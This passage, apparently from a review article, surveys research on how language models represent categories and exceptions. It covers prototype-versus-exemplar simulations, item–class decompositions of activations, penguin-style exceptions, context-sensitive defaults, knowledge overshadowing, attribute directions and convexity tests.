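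Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that this order can come from a learner with no abstractions. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes. Each verb preferred 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000: some preferred by all the verbs, some by its own class and some by that verb alone (or at most one other). The learner kept a separate tally for each verb and estimated the probability of word t after it as

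P(t) = (count of t + k) ÷ (n + 1000k)

where n is the number of words it has seen after that verb. Nothing it learns about "give" affects its estimate for "sell". The number k is a smoothing term, equivalent to having already seen every word k times.

Suppose the learner has seen one word after each of two verbs, and the words are different. With k = 0.001, the learner gives the word it saw after each verb a probability of about 0.5, so the verbs look very different. With k = 1, that word has a probability of 0.002 and every other word has 0.001, so the verbs look nearly identical. On the distance measure both papers use, the verbs are about 0.34 apart with k = 0.001 and about 0.0002 apart with k = 1.

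The verbs within a class count as separated once their average distance exceeds 0.01. The two classes count as distinct once at least a tenth of the verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other. This second criterion compares distances with each other, so it can be met even when all of them are tiny. Heavy smoothing therefore delays the separation of verbs within a class much more than it delays the distinction between classes.

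| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs separate first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

In the remaining simulations, no order emerged. A version of the learner without random noise separated the classes first in 85 per cent of runs. The order in which GPT-2 learned these distinctions may therefore reflect how little each observation changes it. Shani and colleagues found that the agreement of OLMo-7B, an open model, with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. As with GPT-2, this early learning of categories does not show that the model learned a summary of each category before it learned about the members.

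These memorisers are cruder than the exemplar models of psychology, which generalise to new cases by similarity. They keep a separate tally for each verb, so they can't predict anything about a verb they have never seen. Language models do transfer what they learn. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues' models extended a made-up property from birds to robins, so they can't be pure memorisers of this kind. The result undermines one type of evidence for abstraction, and Houghton and Kapatsinski claim no more than that.

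They do suggest a reason why GPT-2 might behave like a learner with a high k. Other work by Kapatsinski suggests that transformers combine what they have seen of a word with what is usual for similar words, and rely more on the word's own record when it is frequent. In simplified form,

estimate = w × (own record) + (1 − w) × (class average)

where w grows with frequency. A prototype theorist could fairly reply that this is a prototype in use. Houghton and Kapatsinski answer that such pooling can result from overlapping representations, without any separate structure for the class. They go on to question the whole distinction. Part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it has in common with "sell", so a network that has learned how "give" behaves has already learned much of what defines its class. This is a reasonable point about models that never store the class separately, but whether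 a given model does so is something that interventions on its activations can test.

### Splitting a word into item, class and the rest

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, look inside the models instead of at their predictions. They used words that can belong to either of two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the activation vectors over many sentences and split the result into four parts:

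M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall mean vector. α(i) is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses, and β(c) is what verbs have in common. The interaction, γ(i, c), is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb. If γ were zero, turning a noun into a verb would move every word's vector by the same amount in the same direction. The researchers split the sentences in half and counted only the variation that appeared in both halves, so that chance differences between sentences wouldn't inflate these components.

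The study covered six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives each part's share of the variation between these averages at the deepest layer, across the models.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The interaction was almost absent in the input embeddings and grew through the layers. It also carried information about word class. After the direction that all verbs share was removed, a probe trained to separate each word's noun uses from its verb uses was right 90 and 94 per cent of the time in the largest model of each family, against about 50 per cent with shuffled labels. So the difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb is partly specific to that word, rather than entirely shared with other verbs.

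Houghton and colleagues conclude that word representations are both abstract and holistic, meaning partly specific to the whole combination. But an interaction is not a stored exemplar, because each average already summarises at least ten occurrences. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages. When the language had no interaction, networks with a standard non-linear step still developed a reliable one in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The interaction was small, but it shows that a network can create such a component without memorising anything irregular. In real models, some of the interaction may also reflect ordinary meaning, since a noun and the verb spelled the same way often mean rather different things.

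This method works because the same word appears in both classes. Penguins are always birds, so they have only one category average, and μ + β(bird) + α(penguin) is just a mean plus a deviation, which fits any vector. Tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins might make a test possible, because botanists call them fruit and cooks call them vegetables. If a model adds an entity's own part to a category vector, moving from a botany text to a recipe should shift all three by about the same vector. A large interaction between entity and category would count against that simple sum, but it wouldn't show that the model stores exemplars.

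### Removing one example

Sensitivity can make one theory look like the other, so a good test needs a prediction that doesn't depend on it. An experimenter could change which examples a model sees, reusing Medin and Schaffer's figures, with 1111, 1110 and 0001 in category A, and 0000, 0011 and 1100 in category B. The experimenter would describe them in a prompt as made-up creatures with four features each, ask the model to classify 0101, and then repeat the question with one example missing. The table uses the mean of each category as its prototype and a mismatch value of 0.3 for the exemplars.

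| Examples in the prompt | Distance to A's prototype | Distance to B's prototype | Probability of "A" from exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2.0 | 2.0 | 61% |
| Without 1110 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 59% |
| Without 0001 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 30% |

Removing 1110, which is unlike 0101, moves A's average closer to 0101 and makes "A" more likely under the prototype rule. Under Medin and Schaffer's rule, it makes "A" slightly less likely. Changing the mismatch value can't reverse that, because removing a member of A can only lower A's total similarity to 0101.

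A model may also favour the more common label in the prompt, and removing 1110 makes that label "B". A shift towards "A" would therefore be strong evidence for averaging, while a shift towards "B" could simply reflect this preference. The result would also apply only to categories that the model learns from a prompt. To test what a model learned about birds in training, a researcher would have to train copies of a small model with and without the texts about one unusual bird, then compare how the copies classify other birds.

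## What happens when an entity lacks its category's usual property?

If a model represents each kind of bird as a typical bird plus deviations, it should give a penguin every usual bird property except those that a stored deviation or the prompt overrides. Models do extend a category's properties to its members, though more strongly to members that resemble the category. They handle exceptions less reliably, and a wrong answer about an exception can have at least three causes.

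Suppose a model answers "can a penguin fly?" by adding log-odds of +3 for being a bird and −5 for a stored fact about penguins. The total is −2, so the probability of "yes" is 12 per cent. If the model never stored the fact, the total stays at +3 and the probability is 95 per cent. If it stored the fact but recalls it at only two fifths of its strength, the total is +1 and the probability is 73 per cent. Either way, the model will probably say that penguins fly. It can make a similar error when the prompt supplies the exception, for example by mentioning that a robin has a broken wing, but this changes the total too little.

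| Failure | What the model has to work with | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Only the category's default | Wrong in every phrasing, with or without reasoning |
| Stored but outweighed | The exception, at reduced strength | Wrong when asked directly, right in a familiar passage or after reasoning |
| Stated but ignored | An exception in the prompt | Wrong although the prompt contains the answer |

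All three can happen without prototypes. On the exemplar view, the model may have stored no examples of penguins, or so many examples of similar flying birds that they outweigh the penguin examples.

### Do members inherit a new property?

Made-up properties are a good test of inheritance because a model can't have stored exceptions to them. The COMPS benchmark, published by Kanishka Misra and colleagues in 2023, instead gave real properties to invented members of real categories. It tested models' behaviour but not what produced it. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose "daxable" experiment was mentioned earlier, used made-up properties and studied both. They asked four models whether a property of one category also belonged to a second, using 4,032 pairs, half of them real category–member pairs such as birds and robins.

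The models preferred the right answer for 79 to 90 per cent of pairs. When the question was about a different property (birds are daxable, so do robins have feps?), they preferred "no" 83 to 98 per cent of the time, so they weren't just answering "yes" whenever the two nouns were related. But their confidence in "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for similarity based on people's odd-one-out choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for similarity of word meaning.

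On average, the models leaned towards "yes" even for members that didn't resemble their category. Except for Llama 3 8B, they seldom leaned that way for non-members that resembled the category. Membership therefore mostly decides the answer, and resemblance changes how strongly the model gives it. Similarly, Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds.

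To find where a model represents membership, Rodriguez and colleagues ran it on two questions, one about birds and orchids (answer "no") and one about birds and robins (answer "yes"). They learned a new set of axes for the activation vector and copied the values on some of those axes from the robin run into the orchid run. If those axes encode whether the second thing is a kind of the first, the model should now answer that orchids are daxable. These swaps, described earlier, worked much less often when membership and resemblance disagreed.

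A further experiment trained the search only on pairs where resemblance and membership agree (members that resemble their category and non-members that don't), so a component that tracked either one would have passed. When the researchers tested the component they found on pairs where the two disagree, success dropped substantially in all four models, so the search had found something closer to resemblance than to membership.

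This is some evidence against a strict version of the prototype view, under which penguins should inherit a new property of birds as fully as robins do.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied how inheritance develops. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a three-level tree, with two properties shared at each branching point. The categories had no names, so a model could learn them only from which entities shared properties. They mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models. They also included one more property for one entity and left it out of the training sentences about that entity's closest sibling.

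The models gave the withheld property a higher probability for the sibling than they gave to properties of more distant entities. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, and it faded when they stopped adding the invented sentences. Clustering the activation vectors of OLMo 2 1B recovered the whole tree. A model could produce all of these results without a prototype, by extending a property from one entity to whichever other entity shares the most attributes with it.

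Larger models showed a smaller advantage after the same amount of training text. They learned the individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suggest left them less need to generalise. However, the study's tree contains no exceptions, so the study did not test an entity that lacks one property common to its siblings but shares all the others.

### Does the context switch a default off?

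Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests whether models make such distinctions for 199 pairs of a category and a feature. Fifty pairs involve ordinary objects, such as lemons and yellow; 50 involve stereotypes of nationality or gender, such as men and childish; and 99 use features that the models themselves tended to produce.

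They tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3. Their score compares the feature with the model's most probable next word:

G = log P(feature | context) − log P(top word | context)

If "fast" has a probability of 0.05 and the top word has 0.20, G is log(0.25), or −1.39. G is 0 when the feature is the top word. For a model with flexible knowledge, G should be highest in a context that strengthens the association, followed by the bare sentence, an irrelevant context, a context that weakens the association, and one that contradicts the feature. The table shows how often models put neighbouring contexts in the right order. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

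| Expected order | Example | How often models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening above bare | "with strong engines" above no context | 81.9% for Pythia 14M, 51.3% for Pythia 6.9B, 49.7% for OLMo 3 32B |
| Bare at least equal to irrelevant | no context against "red" | 71.4% for Pythia 14M, 95.5% for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Irrelevant above weakening | "red" above "with broken engines" | 44.7–58.3% |
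| Weakening above contradictory | "with broken engines" above "slow" | 10.1–24.1% |

The rise to 95.5 per cent does not establish better generalisation, because a model passes that test however far the score drops in the irrelevant context, even if it has learned nothing about red airplanes. The first two rows therefore probably show the same trend, in which the feature gains an advantage directly after the bare category name as models grow. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the plain statement more strongly.

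The third row most directly tests whether a model drops a default property when the context counts against it, and no model did much better than guessing. For example, a broken engine lowered an airplane's score for "fast" below the score for a red airplane only about half the time. Some of the test sentences are debatable, though. "Pigs under red lights are pink" is counted as a weakening context, but red light might well make a pig look pinker.

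Agreement of 10 to 24 per cent is too low to be explained by confusion. The models consistently scored "fast" higher after "slow airplanes are" than after "airplanes with broken engines are". Opposites often occur near each other in text, so "slow" may make "fast" more likely. The sentence about slow airplanes also keeps the familiar string "airplanes are fast" together, while "with broken engines" interrupts it. But the problem may extend beyond these sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which used 35 models without instruction training, reports that their predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

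Because the training text of these models is public, Mun and colleagues could check how it expressed each pair. The models did slightly better on pairs when more of the text tied the feature to a reason, as in a passage about ovens that charcoal keeps hot. They did slightly worse when more of it simply repeated the rule. For example, 67 per cent of the sampled text on blueberries being rich in antioxidants was simple repetition, against a median below 2 per cent, and the results for that pair were among the worst. These correlations were weak, at most about 0.2 in either direction, and few were statistically significant.

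### What kind of text makes a default flexible?

To test causes directly, Mun and colleagues trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on short children's stories. One story in every hundred taught the invented fact that creatures called valins are poor or that machines called pezzdens are fast. The stories taught these facts in different ways. Some repeated the fact two or three times, and some described several valins who were all poor. Others gave a reason why a valin was or wasn't poor, or described a valin who wasn't poor without explaining why.

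The table shows how often four of the resulting models put contexts in the expected order.

| Stories in training | Strengthening above bare | Bare at least equal to irrelevant | Irrelevant above weakening | Weakening above contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 3% | 90% | 87% | 8% |
| Varied individuals only | 29% | 56% | 86% | 9% |
| Explained cases only | 62% | 35% | 90% | 9% |
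| All types, easiest first | 51% | 46% | 91% | 9% |

A model that had memorised only the string "valins are poor" would produce roughly the top row. That string appears intact in "the short valins are poor" and "the rich valins are poor", but not in "the valins with no coins are poor" or "the valins with a lot of money are poor". The model would therefore score the two sentences with adjectives above the two with longer descriptions, regardless of what the descriptions mean. It would pass the third test and fail the first and fourth.

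So the 87 per cent is not good evidence that the model understands how money affects poverty. A direct comparison of "with no coins" and "with a lot of money" would be fairer, since both interrupt the string, but the four tests don't include one.

Comparing models within a column avoids this problem, because every model was tested on the same sentences. Repetition has a large effect here. Adding "with no coins" raised the score for "poor" above its score in the bare sentence 3 per cent of the time after repetition alone, compared with 62 per cent after explained cases. Repetition rewards a model for predicting "poor" after one fixed phrase, while explained cases reward it for using the words in between. The drop from 90 to 35 per cent in the second column suggests that explained cases also weaken the default.

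Mixing all the types at random gave the best overall result, 51 per cent, against 47 per cent for repetition alone. The gain is small, and both totals are close to chance, mainly because every model failed the last test. Ordering the stories from easy to hard made no clear difference. The margins of error come from successive checkpoints of the same training run, so they don't show how much a second model trained on the same stories would vary.

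The models' stories show the difference. When Mun and colleagues started a story about a valin, the repetition-trained model continued it with a poor valin who had few possessions. The model trained on all types from easy to hard continued it with a valin called Nira, who "was not poor" and had a big, shiny car.

Training on unexplained exceptions alone gave the worst overall result, about 40 per cent. Mun and colleagues say that this training "largely erases the default association", but the instructions for the exception stories forbade any mention of the rule. A model trained only on those stories had never learned that valins are usually poor, so it had no default to erase. Showing that exceptions damage a default would require teaching the model the default first.

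### Not stored, or outweighed?

These experiments mostly change the context, but to answer correctly that penguins can't fly, a model must have learned the exception in training. If it didn't, it can fall back on the category's default, and this reliance on defaults is easy to miss because they are usually right. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

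One study sorted models' answers by how the model probably reached them. Exact recall depended most on the middle layers, while guesses and rules of thumb depended more on late layers at the last word of the prompt. To study stored deviations, researchers should therefore use entities for which the default answer is wrong, such as a Swedish author with an Italian name.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't access. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the answer when given the original passage up to where the answer appears. It counts as knowing the fact only if it can also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played its first show but fail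 to name the band when asked who played their first show at that club.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without a reasoning step. The gap was wider for facts from little-read pages. The table gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Facts | Stored | Recalled directly, if stored |
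|---|---|---|
| Most-read fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least-read fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. Since each question needed only one fact, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model find the fact rather than work it out.

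Missing facts are a much larger problem in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion version. So when a small model says a little-known flightless bird can fly, it may well never have stored the deviation, while a large model more likely stored it but can't retrieve it.

A rarely read fact isn't necessarily an exception, though, since most obscure birds fly. The same method would work for an exception such as the kakapo, a flightless parrot. A researcher could have the model complete an encyclopaedia passage cut off just before it states whether the kakapo flies, then ask the question without the passage. If the model completes the passage correctly but answers the question wrong, it encodes the deviation, but the deviation doesn't control its direct answer.

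Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied direct competition between common and rare facts. They trained models on artificial sentences that shared most of their words but had different endings. One ending was common and the other rare, as with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The measure of interference was

R = P(common ending | rare prompt) ÷ P(common ending | common prompt)

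If a model gives the common ending 30 per cent of the time after the rare prompt and 90 per cent of the time after the common one, R is 0.33. Zhang and colleagues found that R grew in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities: how much more frequent the common fact was than the rare one, how long the prompt was relative to the distinguishing words, and the size of the model. Raising the common fact's relative frequency from two to ten times therefore increases R as much as raising it from ten to fifty times.

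For exceptions, this predicts that a single word like "penguin" will lose influence as the prompt adds more text typical of birds. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

A high R doesn't by itself show that the model had stored the rare fact, because a model that never learned it could also give the common ending. Better evidence comes from a correction that Zhang and colleagues apply when the model chooses its next word. They remove the neglected word from the prompt, see what the model would have answered anyway, and favour answers that became more likely because of the word:

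new score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without the word)

Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 with the full prompt and 0.6 without the word "singer", while the right answer, a real singer, has 0.1 and 0.01. The wrong answer scores −0.41 and the right one 2.30, so the right one is chosen despite its lower probability. On one test of overshadowed facts, this correction raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent for Mistral 7B. The correction adds no knowledge, so in the cases it fixed, the information must already have been affecting the model's probabilities, but too weakly to produce the right answer.

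The finding about model size is hard to reconcile with that of Sobotka and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models compress more, so common patterns absorb rare ones. Sobotka and colleagues argue that larger models memorise individual facts and generalise less. However, one experiment tested rare facts that the models had seen, while the other tested properties that the researchers had withheld. Researchers could test both explanations on the same fact by using an invented tree with one explicit exception.

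### When the prompt states the exception

A model can give the usual answer even when the prompt states an exception. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0 per cent chance that the cat would be alive. When they put the dead cat in a longer list of the box's contents, it answered 50 per cent, as in the famous thought experiment with a live cat. This is a single example from a 2024 model, but their correction also helped on a test where the prompt asks for an altered ending to a well-known proverb, raising Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 28.8 to 41.9 per cent. When a model ignores a statement in the prompt, that statement may therefore often have been outweighed in the same way as a stored fact, although here the prompt shows that the exception was available.

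Models do much better when asked directly to reason about an exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on problems built on generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". In one problem, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is both a penguin and a bird. The model should infer that Tweety doesn't fly, because the more specific rule overrides the general one. In another, one premise is that Tweety doesn't fly, which should cancel the inference from "birds fly".

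In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's tests, the best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 96 to 97 per cent right across 15 uncontroversial types of problem, and strong models did uniformly well when the premises cancelled the default. Nonsense categories produced nearly the same pattern of answers, so the models weren't relying only on facts about birds. These results seem to conflict with the near-chance results for weakening contexts, but the two studies used different methods. Mun and colleagues measured word probabilities in models trained only to predict text, whereas Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked mostly instruction-trained models an explicit question. A model may be able to apply an exception when a question draws attention to it, yet fail to apply it when predicting ordinary text.

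Several of these models also seemed to treat defaults as strict rules. On problems like "cats are cute, Chuck is a cat", they accepted "Chuck is cute" as a reasonable inference 80 per cent of the time on average. When asked whether it follows deductively, they correctly answered "no" only 25 per cent of the time. They may have read "cats" as "all cats", or failed to distinguish the two kinds of inference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for many of the better models, by 11 points on average among those that started above 75 per cent. In their written reasoning, they sometimes rejected a sensible default because exceptions exist. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

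A category's default property can be one that most members lack. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true although only adult females do. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports that all twelve models tested rated such properties as more characteristic of their kind than properties that are merely common or striking. A prototype made by averaging ducks would have a low value for laying eggs, so either the models' default for ducks is not an average or these ratings draw on something other than that default.

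Speakers often imply an exception instead of stating it. If someone says, "Anahita thanked her boss, and hey, guess what, she meant it!", listeners tend to infer that Anahita doesn't usually mean it. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people make this kind of inference, but that among the models tested, mostly large ones with step-by-step reasoning did. The models' judgments of what is normal also often differed from people's. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached even moderate agreement with people on both typical and atypical events. If a model doesn't represent sincere thanks as normal, the remark won't register as odd, and the model will miss the implied exception.

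## Can an entity's attributes be read off as coordinates?

If a language model represents a penguin as a point in a conceptual space, a researcher should be able to read off its size, flying ability and swimming ability as separate numbers, without reference to a typical bird. This works moderately well for many attributes. Changing one number while leaving the others alone works less well, and is a stricter test of whether the model treats the attributes as separate coordinates.

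### How sweet is a banana?

Reading a food's sweetness from its vector requires a direction for sweetness. A common method is to subtract the average vector of a few foods that aren't sweet from the average of a few that are, but the result depends heavily on the choice of foods. If bananas are the only sweet example, the direction may partly represent being yellow.

In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) replace the examples with a description of an imaginary food. They measure a banana's sweetness as the dot product of the model's vectors for "a very sweet food" and "food item banana". They tested this on 590 foods that people had rated for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami, counting how often the method put two foods in the right order. The table gives averages over the six qualities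 for Llama 3 8B. In the pairwise baseline, the model is prompted to choose which of two foods is, say, sweeter.

| Method | Right order |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Description, no fine-tuning | 53.5% |
| Description, fine-tuned on 123 properties | 72.4% |
| Description, also fine-tuned on rankings from other senses | 72.6% |
| Pairwise question, examples in the prompt | 51.2% |
| Pairwise question, fine-tuned on rankings | 68.6% |

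Without fine-tuning, the method barely beats guessing, because the model's vectors for descriptions lie in a different region from its vectors for actual foods. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model on 123 properties such as "long river", each with seven examples (such as the Nile and the Amazon) and four properties that the examples lack, such as "short river". The training moves each description's vector towards the average vector of its seven examples. So few examples can hardly have taught the model the tastes of 590 foods, so the information was probably already in the model, but the description vectors didn't point to it before fine-tuning.

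The scores do not favour coordinates over prototypes. Every vector in this method has length 1, so the squared distance between a food x and the description p is

|x − p|² = 2 − 2 x · p

So the food with the highest dot product is also the one nearest to the imaginary sweet food. Reading a coordinate is the same calculation here as measuring similarity to a prototype. This "prototype" is an extreme case, since a typical food isn't very sweet.

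The numbers carry some information about degree as well as order. Predicted sweetness correlated with people's ratings at 0.75, though the method rated coffee with sugar much too sweet and cola not sweet enough. In a separate test on recipes, Kumar and colleagues found that the method was too sensitive to shared words, which may explain the error on coffee. For plain physical facts, asking a strong model directly works far better. GPT-4.1 ordered 98 per cent of pairs correctly by size without fine-tuning, compared with 75 per cent for the coordinates from Llama 3 8B.

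### Categories as combinations of attributes

A conceptual space also needs regions for its categories. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds them from attribute directions. Each attribute m has a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m), and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d(m) ≥ τ(m)

This inequality selects a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A category is the region where several half-spaces overlap. Xiong's example defines birds by "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and eagles by the same three attributes plus "can hunt". The extra condition limits eagles to a smaller region inside the bird region, so the hierarchy follows from the attributes and the model needs no separate vector for "bird".

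The region in the example also excludes penguins because they don't meet the condition for flight, however many other bird attributes they have. Dropping flight from the definition would include penguins, but the region would then no longer reflect that birds usually fly.

Xiong's experiments use a graded version that is more forgiving. Each concept has a profile, which lists how far it lies above or below the threshold on each attribute, rescaled to length 1. The degree to which A falls under B is

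Σ φ(B(m)) σ(A(m)) ÷ Σ φ(B(m))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. Suppose "bird" has the profile (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) for feathers, eggs and flight.

| Animal | Feathers | Eggs | Flight | Degree of being a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Penguin | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.59 |
| Tortoise | −0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.48 |

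A cut-off of 0.55 would classify all three correctly. But the penguin's score makes it less of a bird than the robin. This confuses low typicality with weak membership, an error that penguins are useful for detecting.

Xiong also proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that contains both and a broadest concept contained in both. This is true of any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, including one made from random vectors, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. That evidence has to come from checking whether the attributes and the hierarchy are correct.

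To test that, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts from WordNet, and used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and label which objects had them. Xiong fitted the directions with linear discriminant analysis, the method that Park and colleagues adapted for category vectors, and compared them with a simpler baseline built from averages. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found. Random directions scored between 33 and 50.

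| Domain | Attributes: fitted | Attributes: averages | Hierarchy: fitted | Hierarchy: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Across three models, the fitted directions performed better in 29 of 30 such comparisons, all except the plant hierarchy in Mistral 7B. Many attributes can therefore be read from these vectors with a single direction and threshold, at least as GPT-4o defines them.

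However, high scores do not show that each attribute has its own direction. For example, a set of 100 animals might include 40 birds, 36 of which fly, with two bats as the only other flying animals. A direction that detected only birds would correctly identify 36 of the 38 flying animals, missing both bats and wrongly including all four flightless birds. Its F1 score would still be 92, higher than any attribute score in Xiong's study. Scoring "can fly" separately on penguins, ostriches and bats would show whether the model encodes flight itself or only attributes that usually accompany it.

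The graded method for combining categories also conflicts with Xiong's definition, under which anything that is both a horse and a zebra must have all the attributes of both, including stripes. The method takes the smaller of the two values on each attribute, so the stripes largely disappear. It keeps only what horses and zebras share, which should describe a broader category, such as hoofed animals, rather than a narrower one. The top answers for "horse and zebra" were horse, pony and stallion, none of which is a zebra. The results for single attributes and for the hierarchy don't depend on this method.

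### Are the regions convex?

An overlap of half-spaces is always convex, so Xiong's construction assumes Gärdenfors's claim about natural concepts and does not test it. Showing that a flat boundary separates birds from other animals is not enough to support the claim either, because with 500 animals in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any group from the rest, even a random one.

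Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, test convexity more directly. They take two inputs that a network puts in the same class, pick ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their vectors at some layer, and run the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of points that stay in the class. For a second measure, which allows for curved regions, they link each vector to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest path between two members of a class, and count how much of the path stays in that class.

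Tětková and colleagues found approximate convexity in networks for images, sound, movement, medical scans and text, and it generally increased when they trained the networks further on the classes. The last layer is always convex on the straight-line measure, because the labels come from a linear classifier, so only the earlier layers provide evidence. Classes that were more convex before this training tended to be recognised better afterwards. The correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, although the researchers call the association strong.

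Their one text model was RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing words, and its classes were the topics of newsgroup posts. Nobody seems to have published the same test for entity categories in a recent language model. It would be simple to run. A researcher could take the vectors for "robin" and "penguin" at a middle layer, replace one with a series of blends of the two, and ask the model each time whether the thing is a bird. If the answer changed to "no" for blends in the middle, that would count against both half-spaces and a single bird prototype, and would fit a model that compares new cases with separate clusters of stored birds. A steady "yes" would not decide between half-spaces and a single prototype, since both produce convex regions.

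There is some reason to expect convexity inside these models, because an attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies within the convex region they span. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses this fact in a study of the vision model DINO, and describes concepts as convex regions whose corners, called archetypes, serve as prototypes. These reference points are extremes rather than averages, as with "a very sweet food".

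### What overlapping attributes do to an edit

Coordinates are most useful if each can change independently. Chemical elements are a convenient test because their attributes are exact and closely related. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about the first 50 elements and trained probes for attributes such as atomic number and group (the element's column in the periodic table). In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions for different attributes became more alike in the middle layers and separated again later.

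The middle layers also held attributes that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A probe could recover an element's group from a prompt about its atomic number as well as from a prompt about its group. In later layers, the probe did much worse with the prompt about atomic number, presumably because the model no longer needed the group to choose its next word.

Overlap makes it harder to change one attribute alone. Suppose two attribute directions have length 1 and a cosine of c. Moving a vector by t along one also changes its value on the other by ct. The unwanted change can be cancelled by moving along d₁ − c d₂ instead, but the vector must then travel further, by a factor of

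1 ÷ √(1 − c²)

This is 1.25 when c is 0.6 and 3.2 when c is 0.95. Editing strongly overlapping attributes therefore moves the vector a long way, possibly to a point that never occurs in normal use. Probes may also exaggerate the overlap. Atomic number and period (the element's row) rise together, so their probes can point in similar directions even if the model has a separate direction for each attribute.

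Besides probing the model, Lei and Cooper used the "prototype plus deviations" equation to construct vectors for elements. They added the deviation given by an element's coordinates to the average vector of the elements, and put the result into the model without using that element's own vector. When the coordinates formed a three-dimensional spiral, with one turn for each trip across the periodic table, 72 per cent of the model's answers were within two of the correct atomic number. A straight line gave 38 per cent. Assigning the atomic numbers at random gave 10 per cent, roughly what guessing would give.

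So the model can use a position that researchers have computed from a few attributes. The case for the spiral itself is weaker, because the straight line had a higher R² (0.89 against 0.82), a measure that penalises large errors heavily, and the same spiral gave 48 per cent with prompts about ordinary numbers. The researchers also chose the average vector as the starting point, so its success doesn't show that the model represents elements as departures from an average element.

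### Moving Paris to Asia

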